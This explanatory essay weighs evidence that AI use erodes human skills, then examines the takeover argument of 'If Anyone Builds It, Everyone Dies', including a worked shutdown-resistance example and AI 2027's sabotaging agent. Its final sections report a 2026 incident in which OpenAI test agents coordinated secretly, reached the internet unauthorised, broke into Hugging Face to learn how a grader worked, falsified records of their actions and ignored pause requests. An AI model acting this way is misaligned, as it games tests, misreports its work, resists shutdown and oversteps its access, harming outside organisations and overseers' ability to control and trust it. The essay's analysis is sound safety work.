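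Both of these experiments took place in a single sitting with adults. Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment on high school mathematics teaching, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide them through the problem did less harm. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after AI-assisted coursework.

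The evidence is thinner for writing, the activity Eisikovits was worried about. The MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) examined people who wrote essays with AI and introduced the phrase "cognitive debt" for what they might be accumulating. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples. An experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants is a better test of his concern. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, ChatGPT significantly improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or whether they could apply it elsewhere. Participants also checked their own work less, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". Better essays without more learning are already a problem for teachers who use essays to judge whether students can think.

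### When AI helps people learn

In contrast, one randomised trial found higher test scores among students given access to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without access to an AI assistant and then took a test without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. According to the review of skill formation, Contractor and Reyes ran the trial with 211 participants. Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of their advantage may not be learning.

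This trial's results may differ from the others' because of what people asked the assistant to do. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains were among students who used it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In Anthropic's experiment, according to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

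Participants chose for themselves how to use AI, so these results do not show that it harms only people who use it lazily. Liu and colleagues' data suggest how much that choice matters. Some participants in the AI group said they had not used the assistant, and the chat records mostly confirm this. They had therefore done much the same work as the comparison group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77%. The assistant cannot explain that gap, so people who turned down help were probably more able or more determined to start with, a difference that the three easy questions at the beginning had not revealed.

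The same doubt applies to the larger studies of people outside experiments. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who also qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. Perhaps the contestants used AI to practise rather than to avoid practising, or would have improved whatever they did.

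Bastani and colleagues' experiment varied the tool itself instead of leaving everything to the students' habits, and the version built for teaching did less harm. Together with the positive trial, this makes it likely that the damage depends on how people use AI and how companies design it. Eisikovits's essay overstates the case by treating the loss as a consequence of using AI at all. His argument would be stronger if he claimed that most people will take the easy option. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of those offered an assistant said they used it mainly to get the answers.

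### Chance encounters

People like to stumble on a place, a person or a pastime and to look back later on how accidental it was. Eisikovits fears that recommendation systems are removing this pleasure. These systems use a person's past choices, and those of people with similar tastes, to predict what she will choose next and show it to her. He writes that their role is to reduce serendipity and replace it with "planning and prediction".

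This describes the systems' purpose, which may differ from their effect. Someone whose local radio station played the same 40 songs may hear 400 on a streaming service. The software picked each song because it expected her to like it, but she did not plan to hear it, and one may still surprise her and lead her to take up an instrument. Whether an encounter is the kind of accident Eisikovits describes depends partly on how it looks to the person recounting it.

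Variety is easier to measure than chance encounters, but a recommendation system can increase it for each person while reducing it across a group. Suppose ten friends each read five books, all different, so that they read 50 titles between them. If a system then persuades all ten to read the same eight books, each friend reads more titles than before, but the group's total falls from 50 to eight. A researcher could therefore find that the system broadens taste or narrows it, depending on whether they count titles per reader or across the group.

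A fair test would also need a realistic comparison, since bookshops put bestsellers on the front table long before algorithms existed. People with narrow tastes may also follow more recommendations, which would make it look as if the recommendations had narrowed their tastes. Switching the system off for a random group of users would address that problem, but the experiment would measure only what people do on the platform. Eisikovits's worry is more convincing when it concerns what people stop doing elsewhere, such as wandering into a shop because they have nothing to watch.

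Even if Eisikovits is right about the effect, chance encounters support his argument less than the other two examples do. Judgement and critical thinking are abilities that people may take years to rebuild or never acquire, whereas someone who wants more chance encounters can leave their phone at home for a day.

### Whether losing a skill is "existential"

Calculators and satellite navigation fit the mechanism Eisikovits describes, in which a machine takes over a task, people practise it less, and they get worse at it. Lenharo reports that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, but hardly anyone considers it an existential threat in any sense. Eisikovits knows this objection, and observed in the same interview with CommonWealth Beacon that every new technology makes people worry about being replaced and that writing displaced oral storytelling traditions. He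 therefore needs some reason to think that AI is different.

Eisikovits calls the loss of these abilities existential because people consider them "essential to being human". But people have considered many things essential. A Polynesian navigator who crossed the ocean by the stars might have said so of navigation, and a bard who knew thousands of lines by heart might have said so of memory. If the test is what people think, losing those skills was existential too, and humanity has been through several such losses. If the test is stricter, he has to say which abilities pass and why.

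Boyd shares much of Eisikovits's concern in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He declines to define human nature, but he draws a useful distinction between knowledge that people want as a means to something else and knowledge worth having for its own sake. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke of AI glasses as a way to avoid a "cognitive disadvantage" against colleagues and competitors. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, spoke of education as a means of freedom and said that to deny it was to defeat "the very end" of a person's being.

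Patients want adenomas found and do not mind whether the doctor or the software sees them first, so a doctor's lost skill matters only if it leads to missed cancers. Thinking for oneself is much easier to defend as valuable in itself, even when a machine could do it faster. This is a problem for the essay because the long-term evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy and accounting, while the studies closer to critical thinking mostly show that people failed to learn something in one session.

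Another reply is that AI takes over many kinds of thinking at once, whereas a calculator leaves its owner to decide what to add up. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that generative AI is the first technology to automate "various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation", and Liu and colleagues describe it as a support that solves anything and rarely refuses. Someone could use the same assistant to plan a journey, answer a letter from her sister, choose a school and decide what to think about a war. This is the best reason to expect AI to do more harm than satellite navigation did. But it is still a prediction, because each of these studies tested one narrow skill, and poor results on fraction problems in one session don't show that people will lose the habit of thinking.

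Eisikovits does not address this gap between particular skills and general ones. Midway through the essay, he writes that people will gradually lose the capacity to make "these judgments", meaning the ones they hand over, such as who gets a loan. By the end, he writes that algorithms are undermining people's "capacity to make judgments" in general. He also moves from saying that AI "can" degrade abilities to saying that it is "already" doing so. He had no evidence for either change in 2023, and the later studies support his initial, narrower claim much better than his final one.

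Something similar happens with the word "existential". The Scientific American title calls AI an existential threat, then adds that it is not the kind readers think. The title is alarming because most readers will take "existential threat" to mean a threat to survival, but the essay rejects that meaning. Eisikovits openly switches to the philosophical sense, and concludes that the species will survive but "our way of existing will be impoverished". That sense identifies the kind of harm, not how bad it is. Moving to a city or losing one's religion can change what it is like to live as a human being, and either can be a disaster or a relief.

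Eisikovits's claim is that AI may diminish many people's lives by doing their thinking for them. That is serious enough to deserve an answer without a comparison to nuclear war, and the harm may be easier to prevent than he suggests. He told his interviewer that lost capacities are much harder to deal with than biased algorithms. Yet Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a Spanish-language article on the Polish study, mentions that pilots get special training to keep up their skills now that autopilots do much of the flying. Clinics could likewise set aside days without AI, and schools could have students write in the classroom. It is less clear who would arrange such practice for decisions that people make at home.

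Rosenbluth also quotes two doctors who disagree about how much the loss matters. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, asks "so what?", since the stethoscope made older ways of examining the chest obsolete and nobody misses them. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answers that AI, unlike a stethoscope, needs people to supervise it. A system's performance can get worse as the world changes after its training, and someone has to notice. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were weakest at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. If many people lose that skill, the danger Eisikovits describes also makes the more dramatic dangers harder to prevent.

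## The takeover argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known argument for the more dramatic danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main conclusion is that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The legal website Lawfare quotes them as saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

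Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this claim does not apply if progress tapers off before superintelligence arrives. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. They worry that developers, who normally learn from failures, may not get another chance after their first serious failure with a superintelligence.

The book's title does not express certainty that everyone would die. The online supplement *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save him, but nobody would mention that first. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* adds that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one.

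The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody writes the systems' goals.
2. Training gives no assurance that a system will pursue the goals its developers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and continued operation.
4. A superintelligence could secure both through computer networks, money and hired people.
5. It would then use the planet for its own ends, and humans would die as a side effect.

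### From training to extinction

Lawfare explains the first step with the book's phrase "grown, not crafted". Nobody can inspect a trained model and tell what it will pursue. Unlike the film's plot, this step doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious, because in the book a system's goals come from its training.

Researchers have already seen training go wrong in small ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the wider argument but describes several cases. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers put it in a version with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had helped it earn rewards during training, so it had learned to do that as well as open chests. In another case, the reward itself was faulty. An agent earned points for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see,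 so it put a bucket over its head.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar on a much larger scale. In "Instrumental Convergence", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a superintelligence with up to ten million strange aims, none of which it could best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free. The second step of their argument therefore doesn't require the AI to hate people, as the killer robot image does, and they write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference".

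*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why developers might not be able to stop a system from seeking power by punishing every attempt they notice. Power often leads to results that people reward, so the punishment could teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching.

The third step goes back to two claims in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might do nothing but count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids calling these "drives"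 because a system could pursue them without any urge to do so, just as most people fill out tax returns only because failing to would interfere with their other goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares add preventing rivals to this list. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first for resources. The first would then have a reason to act before they finished. Until it was ready, it would also have a reason to behave well, since people might switch it off if it did anything suspicious. Unlike the obedient machines that turn on people overnight in films, this superintelligence would already be attempting a takeover while it obeyed, although the end might look just as sudden to anyone watching.

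In the fourth step, the AI doesn't need a robot body. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself to computers its developers don't know about and pay people to do small jobs for it. Each person would see only an ordinary task and know nothing of the others, while the system built up factories under its control. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that the systems might not need to be smarter than people. It asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. In 2025, the think tank RAND studied the separate problem of whether anyone, human or machine, could physically kill every person.

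The fifth step is closer to construction work than to the film's open war. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if a powerful AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

This last step is less certain than the title implies. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. The commenter guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth or a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. On those figures, a system that gave human lives even a tiny weight might spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people would also be a threat, because they have nuclear weapons and could build a rival AI. But a superintelligence might disarm people without killing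 them. If people survived but could never regain control, that would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even though not everyone would have died as the title predicts.

### The shutdown example

A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose a system will finish its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and 0 if it is switched off. Its developers decide to switch it off, and an attempt to resist would succeed with probability s. If finishing the task is worth 1 and nothing else counts, resisting is worth 0.9s and complying is worth 0, so resisting is better as long as s is above 0. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

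The example assumes that the system knows about the shutdown, has some way of resisting it, and picks whichever option has the higher expected value. It also assumes that the task is all that matters to the system, that a failed attempt costs it nothing, and that nobody else will finish the job. Relaxing any of the last three can change the result:

| Change to the example | The system resists only if |
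|---|---|
| Complying is itself worth c | s is greater than c/0.9 |
| A failed attempt costs k | s is greater than k/(0.9 + k) |
| After a shutdown, a replacement finishes the task with probability q | q is less than 0.9 |

If complying is worth 0.5, for example, the system resists only when its chance of success is above about 56%. If complying is worth 0.9 or more, it never resists. In the last row, even a system that valued only the task would accept being switched off and replaced by a better one.

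A system also might not maximise expected value. Developers could train it to stop, as a fixed habit, whenever someone tells it to. It would then never compare 0.9s with anything, so the advantage of resisting would not affect what it did.

The example still gives developers a reason to worry. Suppose complying is worth 0.5 and the system is weak, so that s is 0.1. Resisting is then worth 0.09, so the system complies in every test. If a later version has the same goals but an s of 0.9, resisting is worth 0.81, so it resists. Bostrom described the same danger in 2012, with an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn against them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them.

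But with these numbers, a slight flaw in training isn't enough to cause a takeover attempt. If the developers wanted complying to be worth 1 and training produced 0.95, the system would comply even if it were certain to win. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires training to miss by a wide margin, or to produce nothing like a value for compliance.

### Bostrom's paperclips and Eisikovits's

Bostrom introduced the most famous example of a misaligned goal almost a decade before he set out the general theory. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers give it this goal by mistake, and it turns the whole Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted to show that an artificial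 mind need not have human motives. He thought this could also be good news, because a superintelligence could have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to revolt.

In Scientific American, Eisikovits describes an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which destroys factories and causes car accidents to get raw materials. This description makes the AI sound like an office program that takes an order too far, but Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence. Eisikovits's objection about the limits of existing AI therefore doesn't apply to the example. Eisikovits could have objected that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, or that its makers would not give it such a goal.

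The book's argument also differs from Bostrom's 2003 example. He assumed that designers would choose a superintelligence's top goal and feared they would choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods do not let anyone choose that goal. Picturing a machine that follows a foolish order therefore leaves out the first two steps of their argument.

People often reply that the designers could ask for a limited number of paperclips. Bostrom considers a system with the goal of making exactly 32. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it checks them repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the system, it has no reason to stop, and more resources would allow more checks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a modest goal that would not lead to a takeover.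 A superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would not stop to redesign itself or take over the world, because that would delay the milk. Whether a modest goal is safe therefore depends on how much delay and acquiring extra resources count against it by the system's own standards.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues turned an argument of this kind into a story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI mainly to speed up its own AI research, so each system helps to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of the systems, and the American and Chinese governments both fear falling behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its goals differ from those its developers intended, and staff find signs that it has been sabotaging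 their alignment work. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and whose advice is so good that officials come to depend on it. The successor makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and people willingly build it factories full of robots. In 2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee goes back to systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives, with a handful of people holding enormous power.

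The first ending contains robots, but they come last, after the system has won by being useful. The story also gives a reason, missing from the five steps, for people to continue after they have seen a warning. As a forecast, though, it has the usual weakness of detailed stories, because each added event makes the whole sequence easier to imagine but less probable.

### From useful to catastrophic

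Bostrom argues that because power would be useful for many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow and Thorstad both object to this inference. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him do what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Thorstad says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Pursuing some power is also far from pursuing enough to disempower everyone permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries may seek power without destroying every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

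Each of these examples involves people, who already care about other things. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a trained superintelligence would share those concerns, so the objection depends on how far its values will differ from the intended ones. Thorstad expects some difference, but a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would technically be misaligned without killing anyone. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, and that the keys and tomatoes examples, which also involved very simple agents, come nowhere near showing this.

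Thorstad thinks language models are different because they understand morality. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a system would act, because he tested only its answers. A coding agent that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass can probably also explain why that is wrong. But the model's understanding does make one part of the problem easier, because developers no longer have to write human values down as a formula, as programmers would have had to in Bostrom's 2003 example. They may be able to train a system to act on ideas it already has.

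### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and define its power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the present state, s, and V(s) is the total reward the best plan would collect from s onwards. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from s, averaged over the things it might value.

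Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power in this sense. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or carry on and then choose outcome A or B. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in any order. Carrying on leads to the highest reward in four of the six possible orders. If carrying on led to more possible outcomes, switching off would be best even less often. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that the best plans would usually involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

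Thorstad accepts the theorems but not the conjecture. An agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. The theorems help explain why a dangerous system would be hard to stop, but they do not show that systems will be dangerous.

He also describes a trick that exposes a problem with counting outcomes. Developers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states in the tiny version, it would contain the best outcome in 100 cases out of 102. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. But if any sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, and so have no special reason to go there, then counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour.

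I think the second answer is the right one, and

 it helps Thorstad less than it first appears. Counting sheep looks pointless to a system whose goals concern the outside world, and those are the goals developers train for, because customers pay for work done in the outside world. Such a system has a practical reason to keep running that does not depend on counting outcomes.

Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorems describe what would happen if someone shuffled an agent's rewards, but an agent acts on the rewards it has. The shuffled rewards would matter only if training could easily have produced any of them.

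Gallow finds less convergence. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no lean towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. The leanings he does find may also be slight, since with four options, a 26% chance of picking one, rather than 25%, counts as a leaning. Gallow concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

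*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is a little more favourable to Bostrom. It offers some formal support for the idea that information and all-purpose resources, such as money, energy and computing power, are useful for a wide range of goals. But this support relies on several definitions of power, and the results depend on which one a reader accepts.

Random rewards and random desires don't much resemble what training produces. Most random desires have no pattern. But a system that has learned to earn higher scores may well have learned that more of something is better, which would make resources more useful to it than to Sia. Training also selects for systems that do what people ask, which should make them safer than Sia. The theorems cannot show which of these effects is larger.

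### Whether trained systems have stable goals

All five steps assume that an AI system has goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* denies this, arguing that language models only predict the next element in a sequence, and that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are ordinary software that engineers understand. This describes the agents METR tests poorly, because in those agents the model itself decides what to try next. Reinforcement learning also trains models for more than prediction.

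A system can pursue a goal during one task without keeping it for long. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would protect its goals, because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post about a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow's result about desires suggests the opposite, so philosophers have not settled the question.

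Unstable goals would weaken some steps of the argument more than others. In the shutdown example, the system needs to keep its goal only until it finishes the task, while a secret campaign by thousands of copies over several months would need them all to keep the same goal, or at least compatible ones. But developers would also lose a protection if systems did not preserve their goals. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, because a true friend does not want to stop caring about you.

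### The missing evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. They have an interest in the matter, since they say their own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares only partly explain some of their premises. Nobody can have direct evidence about a machine that does not exist, but researchers can test the argument's earlier steps on existing systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a 2023 test in which the language models that took the most power-seeking actions in games were those trained to maximise their score. That result supports the third step, although a game may reward power more than ordinary work does.

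In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi looked for evidence of three things he thinks the catastrophic forecasts require: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found no evidence of any of them. He says both the book and *AI 2027* present superintelligence as almost certain to destroy humanity or make it obsolete, but this ignores the second ending of *AI 2027*.

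El Louadi mainly criticises the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. He argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. But Good's prediction concerns machines that are better than people at designing machines, and none existed in those sixty years. Believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion without such machines, so its absence doesn't support either side. The book's central claim also doesn't depend on an explosion, since it applies to superintelligence however people create it.

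One of El Louadi's charts shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He reads this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. METR's time horizons have no such limit, and they kept growing quickly after he wrote.

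Events in 2026 weakened some of his other claims. He called the models of 2025 narrow and saw no sign of autonomous agency in them. METR's later results and the break-in at Hugging Face have made that description outdated, although neither amounts to a plan to take over the world. He also wrote that people controlled every stage of AI progress and that models did not speed it up. The redacted METR study from November 2026 counts against the second point, because it suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

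El Louadi's finding about sustained self-improvement without people still stands, because doubling the speed of a human research team is not the same as replacing it. Nor has anyone observed lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. But if it happened on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, nobody would be left to record it. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

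## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. This is the closest real event to the early steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

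The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. OpenAI paid the investigators no fee. It set the dates they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details from their report.

### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in a program. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

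In May, before the break-in, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. A team at the company noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The managers who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents.

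On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had been given an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

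The agents had working login details for Hugging Face accounts by 10 July, and the next day they were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They reached dozens of servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

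The attack ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that his security team had noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, according to the Finnish article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company did not know who was responsible.

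OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed them that day, six days after Hugging Face had expelled them, when a security alert prompted an investigation. It began stopping the tests, linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

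### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect the record of each attempt and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to deceive this grader. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked.

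OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags at the start and passed, so the break-in gained them nothing.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small ways. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious experiments with falsification, but say they could have missed better forgeries. In every case they saw, the agent reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because the same record would also have misled a person reading it.

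Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, doubting that it should. It went ahead after a message on the board gave it permission that the sender had no authority to grant. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." But among the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

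### How it compares with the film and the book

The break-in fits none of the four assumptions behind the killer robot image. The agents had no bodies, and there was no open war. A security team saw strange traffic and blocked it. There was no overnight revolt either, since similar behaviour had been building up in training for two months. As for hatred, Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

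The takeover argument fits the break-in better, though only partly. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems, but they pursued a passing score instead, the kind of misalignment the argument's second step predicts. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials for the group, as agents with instrumental goals would. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, like the deaths described in the book.

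The previous section discussed whether thousands of copies of a system could keep compatible goals throughout a long campaign. These agents did something similar for several days, probably because they had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and agreed on signals for stopping and going ahead. But they also overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause and acted on confident predictions that turned out to be wrong.

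In one respect, the agents behaved quite differently from the machine in the book. Several agreed to ruin their own chances on the test so that others could learn something about the grader, usually after concluding that their own attempt was already spoiled. This resembles the case in the shutdown example where a system accepts being switched off because another can finish the job. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their login no longer worked and waited. One told the others not to bother trying the login.

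Nothing in the published evidence suggests that any agent was seeking power over people or planned anything beyond the test. Their aim was narrow, like that of a student who breaks into the school office to find out how the teacher marks essays.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during hacking tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches, which affected three organisations, began in April. Meta has reported similar behaviour by its own systems, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

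The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The practice therefore can't be due entirely to something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

OpenAI has had many more incidents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. In one alleged incident, on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says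 OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also lists attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government health site. None did significant damage.

### Loss of control or a badly run test

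OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major one and might be the last. In this view, the incident was a small, early loss of control, and a more capable system could do the same with far worse results.

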